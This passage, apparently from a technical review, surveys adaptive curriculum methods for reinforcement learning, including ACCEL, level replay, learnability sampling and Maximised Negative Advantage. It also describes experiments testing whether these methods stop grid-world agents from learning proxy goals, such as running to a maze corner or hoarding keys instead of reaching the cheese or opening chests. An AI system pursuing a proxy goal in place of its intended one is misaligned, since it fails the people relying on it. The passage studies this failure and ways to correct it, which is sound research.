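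Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 updates on 15 × 15 mazes, with five training runs per method, and tested them on 12 other mazes. The replay method in the table is the robust version.

| Method | Share of trials solved |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, 0 to 60 blocks | 62% |
| Robust prioritised level replay | 71% |
| ACCEL, starting from the same random mazes | 88% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 90% |

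The 62% is not comparable with the 0.4 for domain randomisation a year earlier, because both the training and test mazes had changed. Three of the 12 test mazes were also used to choose the methods' settings, which may have inflated the scores slightly.

In new mazes of 51 × 51 squares, agents trained with ACCEL reached the goal in 53% of trials, compared with 25% for agents trained with robust replay. At 101 × 101, the success rates were 7% to 8% for ACCEL and 4% for robust replay. To check that the edits were responsible for ACCEL's advantage, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited mazes with an equal number of new random ones. After 10,000 updates, these agents succeeded in 58% of trials, compared with 79% for those trained with editing.

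The ACCEL experiments also included training a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. The average return over six test terrains was 61 for domain randomisation, 103 for robust replay and 203 for ACCEL. Starting from easy terrain mattered more here than in the mazes, since ACCEL reached only 141 when it began with random terrain.

The maze comparison measures training in updates rather than steps of play. Each update used 8,192 steps, so domain randomisation needed about 164 million steps for its 20,000 updates. Robust replay needed 327 million and ACCEL 369 million, because both use at least half of their steps only to score levels. These extra steps take little time in a fast simulator, but with a slow simulator or a real robot, it might be better to use them for training. Robust replay also beat domain randomisation in the earlier maze experiments,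 where every method had the same 250 million steps, so extra experience can't explain all of its advantage.

ACCEL needs an edit operator as well as a generator, and the operator also limits which levels ACCEL can produce. If edits change only the walls, cheese that starts in the corner stays there. If edits can move the cheese, ACCEL can produce mazes that the generator never would, provided that each intermediate maze scores high enough to stay in the buffer.

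### Levels written as code

In all of these methods, a level is a choice among options the designer listed in advance, such as block positions or the height of a stump. Mitsides and colleagues instead let a language model write each level as a Python program for Craftax, a survival game with resources, tools, dungeon floors and combat. A program can arrange terrain and creatures, give the agent starting items, change how much damage a blow does or set the conditions for opening the next floor. The game engine stays the same. Each program produces a new layout in every episode, so it defines a small level distribution.

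```
repeat:
    choose a stored level that the agent solves at least half the time
        and whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time
    the language model describes a new variant,
        given the agent's success rates at various skills
    the language model turns the description into a program
    discard the program if it does not run
    train on the full game, new levels and stored levels
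```

Stored levels are chosen at gaps in the curriculum, where the agent can do one thing but none of the next steps tried so far, so that the language model can write a level in between. Among the eligible levels, those with higher learnability are more likely to be picked. A level solved 60% of the time scores 0.24, about five times as much as one solved 95% of the time. Stored levels are replayed using the same formula as in prioritised level replay, with learnability as the score. A fifth of the experience in every update comes from the full game, so the agent keeps practising its eventual task.

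Each program also sets the agent's goal as a combination of game achievements, and the agent receives a code showing which achievements count in the current level. The curriculum therefore selects a task and a level together, and the two must be compatible, because a goal that requires an iron tool is impossible in a world without iron. A program can also make a task too easy by starting the agent with an achievement already completed, so the agent earns no reward for achievements already met at the start.

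Agents trained this way achieved a mean return 17% higher than with the strongest competing method. They also won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. This second result may matter more, because replay alone can't help with a skill at which the agent never succeeds. Here the language model could write intermediate levels that made a first success possible.

Mitsides and colleagues found that more capable language models produced better curricula, so the method's range depends partly on what the model generates. That range is also limited to levels the game engine supports, and the selection rule does not specifically favour levels that separate the intended goal from a look-alike. Because the method selects levels by learnability, it also lacks the guarantee that comes with minimising regret.

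## Scoring levels when the best policy is unknown

One can calculate regret in a small maze from the shortest path, but in most environments nobody knows the best possible return. The algorithm then has to estimate regret from the agent's episodes and the critic's predictions of future reward.

### Positive value loss and MaxMC

Write V(s_t) for the critic's prediction in the state at step t. The critic's error at that step is

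$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is positive when the step turns out better than predicted. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up these errors from each step to the end of the episode, counts negative sums as zero, and averages the results over the episode's T steps:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big)$$

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors. A high PVL means the agent did better than the critic predicted. According to *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), the score across a whole level buffer should start high and fall as the critic becomes more accurate.

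MaxMC, short for maximum Monte Carlo, replaces the unknown best return with the highest return the agent has had in the level so far, R_max:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

*PACE* (2026) gives a simpler version that uses only the prediction at the start of the episode.

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse and far from the corner, so the best return is about 0.98. The mouse has played this maze ten times and run to the corner each time. R_max is therefore 0, and the critic has learned to predict 0. MaxMC is 0 − 0 = 0, the same score an unsolvable maze would get, although the regret is 0.98. PVL is also 0, because nothing went better than predicted. If the mouse then reaches the cheese once by accident and gets a return of 0.95, MaxMC rises to about 0.95 even though the mouse behaves much as before.

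The mouse may get only one chance to reach the cheese by accident in a new maze, because a failed episode uses all 128 steps it is allowed there. If it reached the cheese in 2% of distinguishing mazes, the other 98% would look no better than unsolvable mazes when first played, and the buffer would probably not keep them.

### Buffers full of solved levels

Rutherford and colleagues compared these scores with success rates in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that uses laser distance readings to cross an 11 × 11 metre map. They used their best agent trained with prioritised level replay and MaxMC to score 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%. MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate but not with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the agent could already solve scored as highly as levels it solved about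 half the time.

They also recorded what the buffers contained, averaged over training:

| How the buffer's levels were chosen | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised level replay, PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| Prioritised level replay, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Highest learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

Learnability can't exceed 0.25. The random levels that the last method chose from had an average success rate of 69%, so the regret-based buffers held easier levels than a random draw. This is partly because the buffers leave out impossible levels, but their median success rate was also at least 95%. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the critic, which can't predict returns well when the robot sees so little of the map.

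### Sampling for learnability

Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), measures success rates directly. With the settings for JaxNav, it works like this:

```
repeat:
    draw 5,000 random levels
    let the agent play each for 2,000 steps without updating the policy
    keep the 100 levels with the highest learnability
    make 50 policy updates on levels drawn from these 100
```

Each round uses 10 million steps for scoring and about 6.6 million for training. Because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel, a full run still took only 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation.

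Rutherford and colleagues also tried other scores that are zero for levels the agent always or never solves. Giving all other levels the same score did worse than learnability but beat every regret-based method in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid-world tasks with varying rules. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. The exact shape of the score matters less, although moving its peak to a success rate of 99% gave poor results.

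### Testing on the levels an agent handles worst

Researchers usually test curricula on a few hand-designed levels, which may not include the ones where an agent is weakest. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random solvable levels and had each agent play every level ten times. They then selected the levels where that agent had the lowest success rates, such as its worst 1%, and had it play those again. The agent's score is its average success rate in the new episodes, called the conditional value at risk.

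The new episodes are needed because a level can look hard after a few unlucky attempts. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, give an example in which an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 2,000 levels. After four attempts at each, the quarter with the worst results appears to have a success rate of 19%.

In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but SFL did better than domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and ACCEL on the worst levels. In ordinary grid mazes, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed tests, and SFL again led on the worst levels. With four robots in the same map, SFL beat domain randomisation, but none of the regret-based methods did.

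A comparison with true regret suggests that the regret estimates caused the problem. Rutherford and colleagues restricted the generator to solvable levels and selected those with the lowest success rates, which is close to selecting by exact regret. Agents trained this way matched those trained with SFL. The same rule did poorly when the generator could also produce unsolvable levels, because it selected them. Prioritised level replay and ACCEL also performed better with learnability as the score than with MaxMC.

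### Whether the earlier gains survived

Rutherford and colleagues used more tuning runs for prioritised level replay (90) and ACCEL (270) than for SFL (60), so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the weak results of regret-based methods. They tuned PPO for domain randomisation and used the same settings for every method.

Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) had already found in *JaxUED* that domain randomisation was stronger than earlier papers suggested. They rewrote the main methods in a fast, simple library and compared them with two earlier implementations: the code released in 2021 with the robust version of prioritised level replay, and *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), a library that made training over 120 times faster. The table gives the share of test mazes solved.

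| Code | Domain randomisation | PAIRED | Robust replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 release | 62% | 52% | 71% | 75% |
| minimax | 55% | 63% | 70% | 73% |
| JaxUED | 69% | 61% | 66% | 72% |

In JaxUED, robust replay went from nine points ahead of domain randomisation to three points behind, and ACCEL's lead shrank from 13 points to three, even though its runs used more steps. The three methods had standard deviations of five to nine points across ten runs, so the remaining differences could be due to chance.

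Domain randomisation may have improved because of a change to its training loop. Earlier versions shared a loop with the replay methods, and that loop could discard unfinished episodes. Coward and colleagues wrote a separate loop that starts a new level whenever an episode ends, but they did not test how much this change contributed to the improvement.

Curricula made more difference in the experiments by Gilewicz and colleagues, who trained five simulated four-legged robots on rough terrain with 14 methods, five runs each. Domain randomisation over the full range of terrain was never among the best methods for any robot or test set, but making the random terrain easier often worked very well. On moderately difficult random terrain, the Go1 robot succeeded on 35% of levels after ordinary domain randomisation, 46% after robust replay and 62% after domain randomisation on easy levels.

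On unfamiliar terrain such as long stairs and trenches, the Barkour robot succeeded on 28% of levels after easy training, 37% after training with a replay buffer that scored levels by PVL, and 45% when the same buffer scored them by learnability. But PVL did better on another robot, W01-TEK, where a version of ACCEL solved 91% of the moderately difficult levels with PVL and 84% with learnability.

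The large gains over domain randomisation in early reports were thus partly due to a weak baseline. An adaptive curriculum can still help, but a fair test has to compare it with fixed distributions that have easier levels.

### Maximised Negative Advantage

PVL and MaxMC give high scores only to levels where the agent has done well at least once. On hard levels, the agent is more likely to do worse than the critic predicted. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) builds on this observation with a score called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which picks out episodes in which the agent reached a promising position and then failed to make use of it.

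Suppose that nothing in the environment is random and that V gives the current policy's true expected return. A better policy could copy the agent's actions up to any step t and then carry on as the current policy would. The best possible return is therefore at least

$$\max_t\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big)$$

and subtracting V(s_0) gives a lower bound on regret. For example, an agent might start with an expected return of 0.2 and find a key that raises it to 0.7, then wander off and fail. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.5, because a policy that always fetched the key in this way would average 0.7.

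In practice only the critic's estimate of V is available, and it may be too high. MNA therefore looks a limited number of steps ahead from each point in the episode:

$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \hat V_n^{\max}(s_t) - \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\Big)$$

The first term is the highest estimate reached within n steps of step t, including rewards collected on the way. The bracket is the estimate at the end of those n steps. The difference is large when the agent's prospects rise and then collapse. MNA averages over look-ahead lengths and over the whole episode:

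$$\text{MNA} = \hat C\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\lambda^n\,\hat G_t^{(n)}$$

The factor Ĉ is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Without it, an unsolvable maze could score highly because the critic wrongly predicted success. The rule also gives a score of 0 to solvable mazes that the agent has never solved.

### Building the level while the agent explores it

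Mead and colleagues also tackle the delayed score that makes PAIRED's generator hard to train. Their method, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), scores the generator's choices piece by piece, using the fact that their agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch in front of it:

```
repeat:
    start with a blank grid
    at each step of the episode:
        the generator fills in any squares the agent can newly see
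        the agent acts
    reward the generator for each square, using the part of the
        agent's score earned between that square and the next
    update the agent and the generator
```

MNA is an average over steps, so the algorithm can divide it up in this way. The generator learns sooner which squares caused trouble, and squares the agent never sees don't add noise to the signal. The agent's route varies, so the generated mazes do too.

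The faster feedback made a large difference. In ordinary mazes, agents trained with DEGen solved 96% of the test mazes, compared with only 34% for agents trained with a generator that also learned from MNA but built the whole maze in advance. DEGen also needed MNA. With PVL or MaxMC, it usually did worse than domain randomisation and never did better.

### Mazes that need a key

Mead and colleagues then added a key and a locked door to each maze. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal. In a few, the door blocks the way, so the agent must first fetch the key, which earns no separate reward. All eight test mazes required the key. They also tested the methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives average success over eight training runs.

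| Method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Prioritised level replay, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Prioritised level replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Prioritised level replay, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

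In the key mazes, choosing levels with a poor scoring method was worse than sampling them at random. Agents trained by replay with PVL solved 3% of the test mazes, while those trained with domain randomisation, which kept supplying the rare mazes at their natural rate, solved 52%. Changing only the score from PVL to MNA raised replay's result to 84%. PAIRED also did very badly, probably because neither of its two agents had learned to use the key.

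The gap between the methods widened in the largest mazes. With 17 × 17 training mazes, DEGen solved 78%, replay with MNA 77% and ACCEL with MNA 57%. At 21 × 21, DEGen solved 80%, replay 43% and ACCEL 31%. Mead and colleagues explain that useful key mazes become harder to find by random sampling as the grid grows. They also used half as many updates at the two larger sizes, so the replay methods might have caught up somewhat with more training.

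DEGen takes about 26 hours per run, compared with seven for replay and six for ACCEL. It also requires a clear link between parts of the level and what the agent sees, which is easy in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or on a real robot.

In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better when hard levels are common. An agent that already meets many hard levels may need a score that selects easier ones at first.

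### Rare levels and noisy levels

A simplified calculation shows why these scores can differ so much. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, and the critic's prediction stays constant until the episode ends. PVL and MNA then depend only on the gap between the prediction and the final result. The table gives their averages over many episodes for invented levels.

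| Level | Success rate | Critic's prediction | Regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than predicted | 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Easier than predicted | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

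PVL and MaxMC rank the easy level above the hard one, which is consistent with the presence of solved levels in Rutherford and colleagues' buffers. A key maze that looks ordinary to the critic would resemble the level in the top row, and only MNA gives that level a high score. MNA has this advantage because the critic is too optimistic. If the critic's prediction matched the success rate exactly, PVL and MNA would both equal p(1 − p) in this setting.

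In the coin-toss level, no policy can succeed more than half the time, so there is nothing to learn. All four substitutes still give the level a positive score, which more training won't reduce. The robot experiments have the same problem, though mazes without random events don't. Each robot gets random commands, some of which turn it so much that it can't travel the distance required for success. Gilewicz and colleagues estimate that a Spot robot that followed its test commands perfectly would succeed in only 62% of levels. Its learnability would be about 0.24, close to the maximum, although it would have no room for improvement.

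Variation in returns can also be misleading when success is not all-or-nothing. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) reports that, in several environments, returns vary a lot on levels where agents do very badly. Its version of learnability therefore gives lower scores to levels whose average return is far from the buffer's average.

The evidence for finding rare, hard levels is strongest for MNA, at least in mazes without random events. MNA might also detect distinguishing mazes, if the critic predicts cheese at the corner and the mouse finds none. But Mead and colleagues tested agents that lacked a skill, not agents with the wrong goal. If the mouse never reaches the cheese in a maze, MNA is zero there too.

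To recognise such a maze as solvable, an algorithm needs information from outside the agent's experience. This information is easy to get for grid mazes. JaxUED includes a function that calculates the shortest path from every square to the goal, which gives the best possible return and therefore the exact regret.

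## Testing whether adaptive curricula prevent the wrong goal

With an exact measure of regret, researchers can test separately whether training on high-regret levels corrects a wrong goal and whether an algorithm can recognise those levels from the agent's own play. Most environments mix these two questions together. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both in three small grid worlds. They trained agents on fixed distributions and with adaptive curricula, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

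### The three environments

The first environment is the maze with the cheese in the top-left corner. All three environments have a 13 × 13 grid, random walls and a 128-step limit, and the mouse sees the whole grid. Each environment has one generator that makes non-distinguishing levels and another that makes mostly distinguishing levels, and α is the share of levels that come from the second generator.

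The first environment is the familiar maze with the cheese in the top-left corner.

In the second environment, most training mazes have the cheese lying on a dish at a random square, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Distinguishing mazes put the cheese and the dish on separately chosen squares. Touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can no longer get the cheese, whereas a mouse in the corner maze can still get it after visiting the corner. The network receives the dish's position in six identical layers of its input and the cheese's position in only one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra layers to encourage agents to rely on the dish and make the failure clearer.

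The third environment adapts the keys-and-chests game of Langosco and colleagues. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so 7 of the keys are useless. In both kinds of level, the mouse can open at most 3 chests, and the episode ends when it opens the third.

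The proxy goal is harder to define exactly in this environment. One version rewards keys as well as chests, and a mouse with that goal makes long detours for keys it doesn't need. But even the best route to the chests may include a short detour for a spare key, and in some layouts all the keys lie on the best route. The experiments therefore classify levels by the number of keys and chests alone, which is only approximately right.

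### Training methods and regret estimates

All the agents use the same type of memoryless network and learn by PPO. The experiments compare domain randomisation with two adaptive curricula, robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL. Each adaptive curriculum runs with two regret estimates, which makes five training methods.

ACCEL makes 12 small random edits to each maze it copies, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, these edits never move the cheese or the dish or change the number of keys or chests. ACCEL can therefore produce many variations of a distinguishing level it has already found, but it can't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

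The first regret estimate is the agent's highest return so far in the level minus its current average return there. It resembles MaxMC, but uses measured returns where MaxMC uses the critic's predictions. Neither estimate needs knowledge of the game.

The second estimate replaces the highest return seen with the highest return possible, which a solver calculates for each level. In the corner maze, if the shortest path to the cheese has d steps, the best return is

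$$\gamma^{\,d-1}$$

In the dish environment, the solver treats the dish as a wall unless the cheese is on it, because stepping on an empty dish ends the episode.

Keys and chests need a longer calculation, because the best route depends on the order in which the mouse visits objects. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, a full plan uses three of the keys and all three chests. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three keys in order and 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders for the chests. There are also five ways to interleave them so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. This gives

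$$720 \times 6 \times 5 = 21{,}600$$

plans. The solver uses shortest paths to work out when each plan would open its chests, and keeps the plan with the highest return. The mouse may pick up other keys or open other chests on the way, but this can only raise its return, so the best plan still gives the true maximum.

A solver like this exists only because the games are so simple. The experiments include it to show how well the curricula could work with a better regret estimate than anyone has for complex environments.

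| Environment | Steps of training per run | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 200 million | 8 |
| Cheese on a dish | 200 million | 3 |
| Keys and chests | 400 million | 5 |

The values of α ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points. After training, each agent played 256 levels from the distinguishing generator for 512 steps each, long enough for at least four episodes per level. Some of these levels have no solution, so the average score of the agents trained with α = 1 is the best one can expect.

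### At what share of distinguishing levels each method fails

Domain randomisation failed in all three environments when distinguishing levels were rare. In the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests environments, it produced agents with the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In the cheese-on-a-dish environment, an α of 1% was enough to prevent this.

The 10% threshold in the corner maze is surprisingly high. At α = 1%, a full run contains about 15,600 mazes with the cheese away from the corner, but the mouse still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, displacing 2% of the coins largely fixed the problem, so a share that works in one environment may not be enough in another.

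All four adaptive methods prevented the failure at α = 1% in the corner maze, and some did at lower values. In each environment, at least some adaptive methods worked at values of α where domain randomisation did not. ACCEL with exact regret did best, working in all three environments at every positive α tested. Even at α = 0.00001, where only about one new maze in 100,000 came from the distinguishing generator, it produced a mouse that went for the cheese.

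The other adaptive methods failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Robust replay with estimated regret was generally the least reliable of them. With a few exceptions, performance improved with exact regret and with the ability to edit levels. Searching for high regret helped, which fits Theorem 2, but most of the searches ended well short of minimax regret.

### Distinguishing a wrong goal from a lack of skill

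An agent could get a low return in distinguishing levels simply because it navigates badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore measured the trained agents' true return in non-distinguishing levels, in addition to the proxy-goal scores described earlier.

In the corner and dish environments, every method got a high return in non-distinguishing levels for every training distribution, which means the agents could find their way through a maze. In distinguishing levels, the proxy return was high where the true return was low, so the agents were reaching the corner or the dish instead of the cheese.

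The dish environment separates the two measures most cleanly. An episode ends when the mouse touches either object, so it can't collect both, and a mouse that reaches neither scores low on both measures. The corner maze separates them almost as well. Collecting the cheese ends the episode, so a mouse that goes straight to the cheese scores on the proxy only when the corner is on its way.

For keys and chests, the proxy score is the average number of keys the mouse carries. The mouse can open at most three chests, so if it carries more than three keys, it has collected some it can't use. This score is weaker evidence than a direct proxy return, but it followed the same pattern as the results in the other two environments.

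In earlier studies, some large gains for curricula came from comparing them with weak versions of domain randomisation. These tests address that problem because the agents trained with domain randomisation did well in ordinary levels, so poor general training can't explain their failure. Better settings might still have made them more robust to rare levels. PPO used the same configuration throughout, except that the setting controlling how random the actions are was different in keys and chests.

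With α = 1, every keys-and-chests level in training was a distinguishing level, with many keys and few chests, and the resulting agents did worse in ordinary levels with few keys and many chests. A curriculum that corrects the goal should therefore keep some ordinary levels in training.

### How rare levels become common in training

To see why the adaptive methods worked, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured what share of the levels each curriculum chose were distinguishing, averaged over training. The share was higher than α for every adaptive method in the corner and dish environments. In keys and chests it was higher only with exact regret.

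How far a curriculum can raise the share of rare levels in training depends on how many it finds. For every batch of mazes that updates the policy, robust replay scores an average of two batches of new mazes, or about 3.1 million new mazes per run in the corner environment. With α = 0.00001, only about 31 of these come from the distinguishing generator. Even if the buffer kept all 31, they would fill less than 1% of its 4,096 slots. The replay rule could still select them more often than that if they had the highest scores.

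ACCEL scores only one batch of new mazes for each batch of training, so it would find about 16 distinguishing mazes in the same run. But it also scores a batch of edited copies. The edits don't move the cheese, so if the cheese is away from the corner in the original maze, it is away from the corner in the copy too. If every copy scored highly enough to stay in the buffer, copies of a single distinguishing maze could fill it after 12 doublings. In practice, the mouse would start to learn from these mazes before then, and their regret would fall.

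The copying depends on the first few mazes getting a high score. Exact regret is high as soon as a mouse fails in a solvable maze. Estimated regret still worked at α = 1%, even though it is 0 for any maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese. It probably worked because a mouse early in training moves less predictably and sometimes reaches distant cheese by accident. The buffer records that success, and the maze gets a high score later when the mouse runs past the cheese to the corner.

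### Keys and chests with estimated regret

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation in the keys and chests environment. The curriculum gave the agent fewer useful levels than random sampling would have.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to get a high return by accident in this environment. A mouse with a key soon bumps into a chest when the maze has ten, but when there are only three, it rarely opens them all quickly unless it is already heading for chests. The highest return seen in a distinguishing level is therefore often well below the highest possible.

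The step limit also matters, because opening chests late reduces the return only slightly, while failing to open them before the episode ends reduces it a lot. Suppose the best route opens the three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60. With γ = 0.999, this gives a return of about 2.89. A mouse that gathers more keys first and opens the chests at steps 90, 100 and 110 still gets about 2.72. But if the detours leave time for only one chest, at step 100, its return is about 0.91.

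The table compares this last mouse's regret in that level with its regret in an ordinary level. The numbers are invented, but they show how the two estimates can rank the levels in opposite orders.

| Level | Best possible return | Best return seen | Current average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

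A curriculum using exact regret would choose the first level, where the mouse misses two chests because it prefers keys. With estimated regret, it would choose the second, where the mouse's returns vary but its goal causes little harm. ACCEL would then add edited copies of the second level to the buffer, displacing more of the distinguishing levels. Domain randomisation avoids this because it keeps drawing distinguishing levels at the rate α.

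In this case, ACCEL's extra flexibility made it perform worse than robust replay. More generally, Mead and colleagues argue that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Their replacement score, MNA, might help with keys and chests, but they did not test it on agents with a wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest two other ways to improve the estimate. A second agent could provide the comparison return, as in PAIRED, though this would help only if that agent didn't also hoard keys. The estimate could instead use the critic's predictions.

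They also make a broader argument for regret-based training. More capable AI systems could be better at finding or building the rare situations in which another system's goal goes wrong, so the method might improve along with the systems it is meant to correct. The keys-and-chests result shows that this depends on what the adversary measures. A stronger search guided by a biased estimate can find worse training levels than a weaker one.

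### Training for longer on the same distribution

To test whether domain randomisation only needed more time, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended its training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps in the dish environment, where it had done best.

At α = 0.001, the extra training gradually corrected the agents' goal. At lower values, the benefit shrank as α decreased, and even after 1,500 million steps the agents were less robust than those most adaptive methods produced within 200 million.

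This is less surprising given that a run of 200 million steps contains roughly 1.56 million mazes, and a run of 1,500 million steps contains roughly 11.7 million.

| α | Distinguishing mazes in 200 million steps | In 1,500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15,600 | 117,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,560 | 11,700 |
| 0.0001 | 156 | 1,170 |

At α = 0.0001, the longer run still contains fewer distinguishing mazes than the standard run at α = 0.001, which had not been enough. Their total number can't be all that matters, because they also compete with ordinary mazes in each update. But the training needed to see a given number of them rises quickly as α falls. An agent would need 15 billion steps at α = 0.0001 to see as many distinguishing mazes as the long run contains at α = 0.001.

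The long runs also partly answer the objection that the main comparison is unfair because the adaptive methods get more play. Each method updates its policy on 200 million steps, but the adaptive methods play another 400 million only to score levels. This triples their total play, and a run takes about twice as long, 80 minutes instead of 40. In the dish environment, domain randomisation updated its policy on 1,500 million steps, two and a half times the adaptive methods' total play, and still did worse at low α. There is no such test for the corner maze or for keys and chests.

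Extra play alone is also not enough to prevent the wrong goal. The curricula that selected levels for low return failed even though they had the same buffers and scoring phases. ACCEL with estimated regret also failed in keys and chests.

### Edits that can create distinguishing levels

If α is 0 and no edit can move the cheese, ACCEL never produces a distinguishing maze, so even calculating regret exactly can't help. To test how much the edits matter, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the version of ACCEL from the main experiments with three others. In the corner maze, the versions differ in how they treat the cheese when copying a maze. Two of them sometimes or always reposition it using the training rule, which puts it in a random square with probability α and in the corner otherwise.

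| Edits | Cheese in the copy | Chance that the copy of a maze with displaced cheese also has displaced cheese, at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiments | Stays where it was | 100% |
| Occasional reset | Each of the 12 edits has a 1 in 12 chance of placing it by the training rule | About 35% |
| Constant reset | The last edit always places it by the training rule | About 0.1% |
| Unrestricted | The last edit always moves it to a random square | About 99% |

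The version with a constant reset was less robust than the main one, and the version with occasional resets came between them. One would expect this order if much of ACCEL's advantage comes from copying rare levels. With a constant reset, ACCEL can still keep and replay a distinguishing maze, but almost all the copies it makes have the cheese back in the corner.

The result at every positive α therefore depended on both an exact solver and a convenient choice of edits. The main edits can't create distinguishing levels, but they also preserve the feature that makes those levels valuable. In an environment where nobody knows which feature matters, random edits might change it often.

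The unrestricted version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels at every α, with either regret estimate. It could prevent the wrong goal even at α = 0, when the training generator never produced a distinguishing level. But the edits effectively acted as a second generator, with a much higher share of distinguishing mazes than the first. A designer had to let the edits change the cheese's position. Someone who thought of that could also have varied the position in the fixed distribution, and domain randomisation would then have worked too, with α at 10% or more.

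Allowing freer edits did not solve the problem of estimating regret. In keys and chests with estimated regret, the version with occasional resets did as badly as the main version.

### Extra dish layers and cheese near the corner

The six dish layers make the dish environment somewhat artificial. They greatly affected domain randomisation, which was fairly robust with a single layer, but the adaptive methods performed about equally well with one layer or several.

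The curricula also selected almost the same share of distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that extra layers don't stop a curriculum from detecting high regret, although they may change how the agent responds to the levels it receives. This evidence is useful because the extra layers change only how easy the proxy is to learn. A designer usually can't tell in advance which features a network will prefer, and here the adaptive methods did not depend on a favourable choice.

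The size of the advantage over domain randomisation depends on the number of dish layers. The advantage would have been much smaller if the main experiments had used only one.

In another variation on the corner maze, the second generator placed the cheese only in a square region around the corner, while the tests still allowed it anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation failed whatever the size of the region. The adaptive methods selected more of the mazes with cheese away from the corner, and in some cases the agents trained with them learned to fetch cheese from the whole grid.

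Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee this kind of success, because it covers only the available levels, and none of them had cheese outside the region. The agents that succeeded must have extended what they learned near the corner to squares where they had never seen cheese. This generalisation comes from the network's inductive bias.

### Cheese positions that trained mice still miss

An average over 256 random mazes can hide a mouse's failures at particular cheese positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore took one wall layout and starting square, made 122 versions with the cheese on a different free square in each, and recorded each trained mouse's return on every version.

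With larger α or a stronger method, mice generally reached the cheese in more positions. But some mice had blind spots, positions where they failed even though their training method did well overall. This experiment used only one trained mouse per setting and one layout, so it can't show how common blind spots are.

It does show that a good average is not enough to satisfy Theorem 2's assumption, which a single blind spot violates. In deployment, the harm would depend on how often the cheese was in the blind spot. If every position were equally likely, one blind spot would lower the average return by less than 1%, but if the cheese were always in that position, the mouse would fail every time.

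### How far the results apply

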